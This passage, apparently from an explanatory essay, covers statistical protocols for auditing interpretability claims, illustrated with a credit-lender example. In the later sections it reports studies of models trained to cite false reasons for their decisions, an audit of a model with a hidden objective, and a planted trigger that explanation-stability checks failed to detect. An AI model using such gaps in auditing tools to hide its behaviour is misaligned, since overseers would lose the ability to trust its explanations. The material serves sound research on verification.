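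Finally, no single number suits every use. The cost rule allows for this, but its result depends on whose costs are included. Suppose a lender gives a refused applicant the wrong main reason. The lender loses €10 in complaints, and the applicant loses €500 by spending months fixing the wrong problem. Having a person review the case before the letter is sent costs €50. If the lender counts only its own costs, it should never pay for the review. If it includes the applicant's loss, E is €510, and it should skip the review only when the probability that the reason is right is above 1 − 50/510, or about 90%.

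A regulator could stop lenders from ignoring the applicant's loss by publishing the costs to use for each type of decision. Those costs would be rough and open to dispute, but so is the choice of 0.8 or 0.75. People affected by the decisions could also dispute costs more easily than a Jaccard index.

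## How to test an explanation against a threshold

To test a claim against a threshold, an auditor repeats the analysis under a range of permitted settings and counts how often the result supports the claim. Mahale's protocol for circuits works this way. It also requires the company to publish the program that turns a circuit into a claim, and to report the flip rate and the share of runs it discarded. The same approach works for other explanations, but an auditor who can test only a sample of the settings also needs to know how many runs are enough.

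For example, the lender in the previous section could skip a €50 human review only if the main reason in its refusal letter was at least about 90% likely to be right.

### From a claim to a pass or fail

1. Write the claim in full. "Low income was the main reason why version 3 of our neural network refused this applicant" identifies the model and the decision, and an analysis can contradict it.
2. List the permitted variations and give a reason for each. The background rows may vary because one random sample of past applicants is as good as another. The comparison group may vary because the commentary on US credit rules accepts either all applicants or those who only just passed. Retraining is not on the list, because a retrained copy did not refuse anyone.
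3. Fix the rule that turns an explanation into a claim. Here, a short program adds up the scores of related features, such as salary and bonus, and names the group that counted most against the applicant.
4. Choose the threshold, the confidence level and the number of runs before seeing any results.
5. For each run, draw the settings at random from the list and use a new seed.
6. Compute the share of runs that support the claim, with a confidence interval.
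7. Report every discarded run and break the results down by setting.

The test can reveal only disagreements that the listed variations can produce. Lan and colleagues give an imagined example in which researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks. Auditors repeat the study with new seeds and similar prompts, and get much the same results. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". Restoring one component might raise that probability from 10% to 20%, but also raise the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%. The component looks important, although "non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores of the two labels, several components have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim. If they had varied only the seeds and prompts, they would have accepted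 it.

A sharp cut-off in the rule can also decide the verdict. Tajfar and Tajfar checked a known regularity in 12 toy models, using one version of the check that ignored short feature vectors and another that was smoothed. The two versions gave opposite verdicts for two of the models. The smoothed version gave the same verdicts at all 21 settings they tried. The lender's program could partly avoid this problem by returning "no single main reason" when two groups are almost tied.

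The test also needs a rule for runs that produce no acceptable explanation, since more than half of Mahale's analyses produced no acceptable circuit. The safest rule is to count such a run as a disagreement, and to repeat it only if the cause clearly had nothing to do with the model or the method, such as a power cut.

The breakdown by setting matters because an average can hide a setting in which the claim consistently fails. If runs are split equally among 20 settings, and the claim always fails in one but always holds in the other 19, it still holds in 95% of runs overall. The auditor then has to find out whether the one setting is flawed or is the only sound one.

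### How many runs are enough

If a share π of the permitted analyses supports the claim, the chance that n independent runs all support it is πⁿ. To exclude shares below π with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln π

This gives 14 runs for a threshold of 80%, 29 for 90% and 59 for 95%. An auditor who wants to allow for some disagreement needs more:

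| Disagreeing runs allowed | Threshold 80% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

If one run disagrees and the auditor keeps the original sample, the evidence is much weaker. With one disagreement, 14 runs exclude only shares below 70%, 29 runs exclude those below 85%, and 59 runs exclude those below 92%.

The auditor can't make up for this by extending the test from 29 runs to 46 as if 46 had been the plan, because the claim would then have two chances to pass. If the true share were exactly 90%, the claim would pass 7.2% of the time, which is more than the permitted 5%.

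Small samples also reject many good claims. A claim that 98% of analyses support would get through 29 runs without a disagreement only 56% of the time. A test that allows up to four disagreements in 100 runs also excludes levels of support below 90%, and the same claim would pass it 95% of the time.

All these figures assume independent runs drawn from the whole list, so running 59 seeds under one setting tests only the effect of the seed. Pairs of runs are not independent, because each run belongs to many pairs. If 14 runs all agree, an auditor who treated their 91 pairs as separate observations would conclude that at least 97% of pairs agree. But the 14 runs rule out only shares of agreeing runs below 81%, and at 81% as few as 65% of pairs might agree. Mahale avoided this mistake by resampling whole analyses, not pairs, when computing the interval for the flip rate.

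### Randomised models, planted mechanisms and blind teams

A stable claim can still be wrong, so the auditor also needs cases where a sound method should find nothing and cases where the auditor already knows the right answer.

Randomising a network's weights is one way to create the first kind of case. Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and trained a network to memorise them, its explanations could reveal nothing about the link between a scan and the correct diagnosis. In their tests, the networks learned over 95% of the shuffled labels. On handwritten digits, maps from plain gradients changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. An auditor should have less trust in a method that produces convincing maps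 for a network trained on shuffled labels.

The lender's auditor can run the same analyses on copies of the network with random weights. If income ranks first just as often, its ranking isn't evidence of what the real network learned. The method could still be faithful. If the data recorded income in euros and everything else on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with random weights really would depend mostly on income.

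*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which either the features' directions or their activation patterns were fixed to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 for changing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. An auditor could therefore not tell from a high interpretability score alone whether an SAE had learned its features.

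Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Lan and colleagues recommend similar tests for circuits, using transformers built to contain a known mechanism. The InterpBench collection has 86 such transformers.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test of auditing tools. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as a rule for when to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of ten input fields. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite fields the rule didn't use. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool,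 and had to predict 90 others. The researchers also scored whether the agent named the fields the rule used.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. A planted mechanism is therefore a fair test of a tool only if the auditor can't learn the answer by asking the model. The rules were simple and planted in a model with two billion parameters, so the results may not hold for behaviour that arises naturally.

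Separate teams can check the auditor's choices. Each team should choose its settings and write its claim without seeing the developer's claim or the other teams' work, as in the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. Few audits can use enough teams to meet a threshold, since even five teams that all agree exclude only shares below 55%. The teams are most useful for finding a reasonable setting that the auditor left off the list. A coordinator could also give them randomised and planted models without saying which are which, to see whether they report mechanisms that aren't there.

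### Testing whether the threshold predicts correct claims

A threshold is useful only if claims that pass it are right more often than claims that fail. Researchers can check this on models with planted mechanisms. They would run the whole protocol on each model, record whether the claim passed, and compare the claim with the planted mechanism.

Suppose 80 of 200 claims pass the threshold. If 76 of those 80 are right (95%), compared with 60 of the 120 that fail (50%), the threshold separates good claims from bad ones. If about 70% are right in both groups, the threshold is useless. Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of models and test it on another, preferably with different kinds of mechanism, because the value that worked best on the first set may have done so by chance.

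Such a trial would also measure how often a method is misleading, so the auditor would not have to guess. The lender needs claims that are right 90% of the time. If every passing claim in the trial were right, 29 passing claims would be enough to rule out a lower rate. At a pass rate of 40%, getting 29 would take about 73 planted models.

The closest evidence comes from Torrielli and colleagues, who tested activation oracles and found that agreement between repeated answers helped predict accuracy. But all the questions were about finding a secret word, and the repeats varied only the random sampling of answers. The 720 models from Zhong and colleagues would suit a broader trial, because their rules are known exactly and researchers could rerun each tool under many settings.

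### Formal guarantees for attributions

Methods similar to Certified Circuits exist for attributions, but each covers only some of the variation an auditor might care about.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels of a heat map. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, redraws the map each time and records whether each pixel is among the most important ones. If a pixel gets the same answer in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, the method certifies it for any change to the image smaller than

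R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability τ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values.

This works with any attribution method, but the guaranteed range can be tiny. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. Raising every value in a standard 224 × 224 colour image by one step out of 255 changes the image by about 1.5, which is about 15 times R. As with Certified Circuits, a certified pixel can't switch from important to unimportant within the range, but it can lose its certificate. The guarantee applies to the averaged map, not the original, and doesn't cover retraining, a different attribution method or whether the map is faithful.

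*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a stability rate for the prediction. The method keeps only the features that an explanation marks as important, hides the rest, and then reveals a few of the hidden ones. The stability rate is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, the patches chosen by LIME were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

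Estimating this rate requires random, independent draws but no assumptions about the model. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, at most 5% of additions change it, with 95% confidence. If some do change it, 738 draws are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, according to a formula from Jin and colleagues. An earlier method averages the model's answers over copies of the input with features randomly hidden. If each copy keeps a quarter of the features, its guarantee covers at most two additions and applies to the averaged model, which is less accurate than the original.

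The stability rate can be high even when an explanation has an obvious weakness. With 49 of 196 patches visible, there are 147 ways to reveal one more and 10,731 ways to reveal two. The rate for "up to two" could therefore be above 98% even if revealing any one patch on its own changed the prediction. The certificate also doesn't show that a second run of LIME would choose the same patches, which is what the lender's auditor wants to know.

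Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose certifying explanations with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a limit for the next one. For example, a lender could measure how much the explanation changes between reruns for 99 past applicants and take the 90th smallest change as the limit. The change for a new applicant would then stay within the limit at least 90% of the time, provided the applicant comes from the same population as the past ones, or from one that differs in a known and limited way. The 90% is an average over applicants, so it is not a guarantee for any particular person.

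One argument for certifying explanations is a theorem about inputs that are always zero during testing. If one model ignores such an input and another gives it a large weight, both make identical predictions in every test, so no check of accuracy or confidence can distinguish them. When the input became nonzero in a simulation, the first model's accuracy was 82% and the second's was 41%. An explanation that included the weight would have revealed the difference beforehand.

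Their experiments support the certificate less well than the theorem does. The stability values they report are averages over training seeds rather than conformal bounds, and they compare these averages with a fixed limit of 0.20. In one experiment, they planted a rare cue in the training data of a model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. As they planted more of it, the cue's success rate at fooling the model rose from 28% to 88%, while the measured change in the explanation rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The change never exceeded the limit, so the stability check would have passed the compromised model. With a language model, Shakhovska and colleagues found that an audit of explanations on clean text missed the planted trigger.

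### Grading claims and keeping them under review

A verdict can become outdated when someone finds a flaw in the method behind it. Lan and colleagues therefore call for a public platform where researchers continuously review interpretability claims. Researchers would post failed replications, small corrections and partial results that are rarely published as papers, and turn recurring lessons into auditing guidelines.

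Each claim would link to the assumptions and experiments it depends on, down to the particular plot. If an assumption turned out to be false, software would lower the claim's score and alert the people following the claim. If a claim requires three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. Medicine has a comparable system called GRADE, which rates how certain the evidence for a treatment is.

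Critics may object that the field is too young for standards, or that researchers will treat a checklist as proof of quality. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing an audit should only raise confidence in a study. Deciding who sets the scores is harder. They suggest reviewers' votes, expert judgement and AI agents, but accept that the results would often be subjective estimates, so a precise score could look more certain than it is. The platform also depends on volunteers it does not yet have. The links may be more useful than the scores, since an auditor can check whether an assumption still holds without agreeing on a score.

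### A verdict on the lender's claim

Suppose the lender's auditor plans 100 runs and allows four disagreements. (All the results in this example are invented.) Income comes first in 97 runs and credit history in two. One run ends without scores, which counts as a third disagreement. The lower confidence limit is 92%, so the claim passes, and no setting in the breakdown consistently contradicts it. Among 20 copies of the network with random weights, income comes first in four, close to the roughly three expected by chance with six groups of features.

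The auditor then trains 60 credit models to follow known rules and applies the same test to one claim about each model. Of the 45 claims that pass, 43 are right (96%). With so few claims, though, the lower confidence limit is only 87%, below the 90% the lender needs.

The auditor concludes that the claim is stable, but that the evidence does not yet justify skipping the human review. The lender can pay €50 for the review or commission a larger trial, which would justify skipping it if 61 claims passed with no more than two errors among them. The auditor files the verdict with the model version, the list of settings and the trial results. If the lender retrains the network, or someone finds that the planted rules were unrealistically simple, the auditor has to reopen the case.
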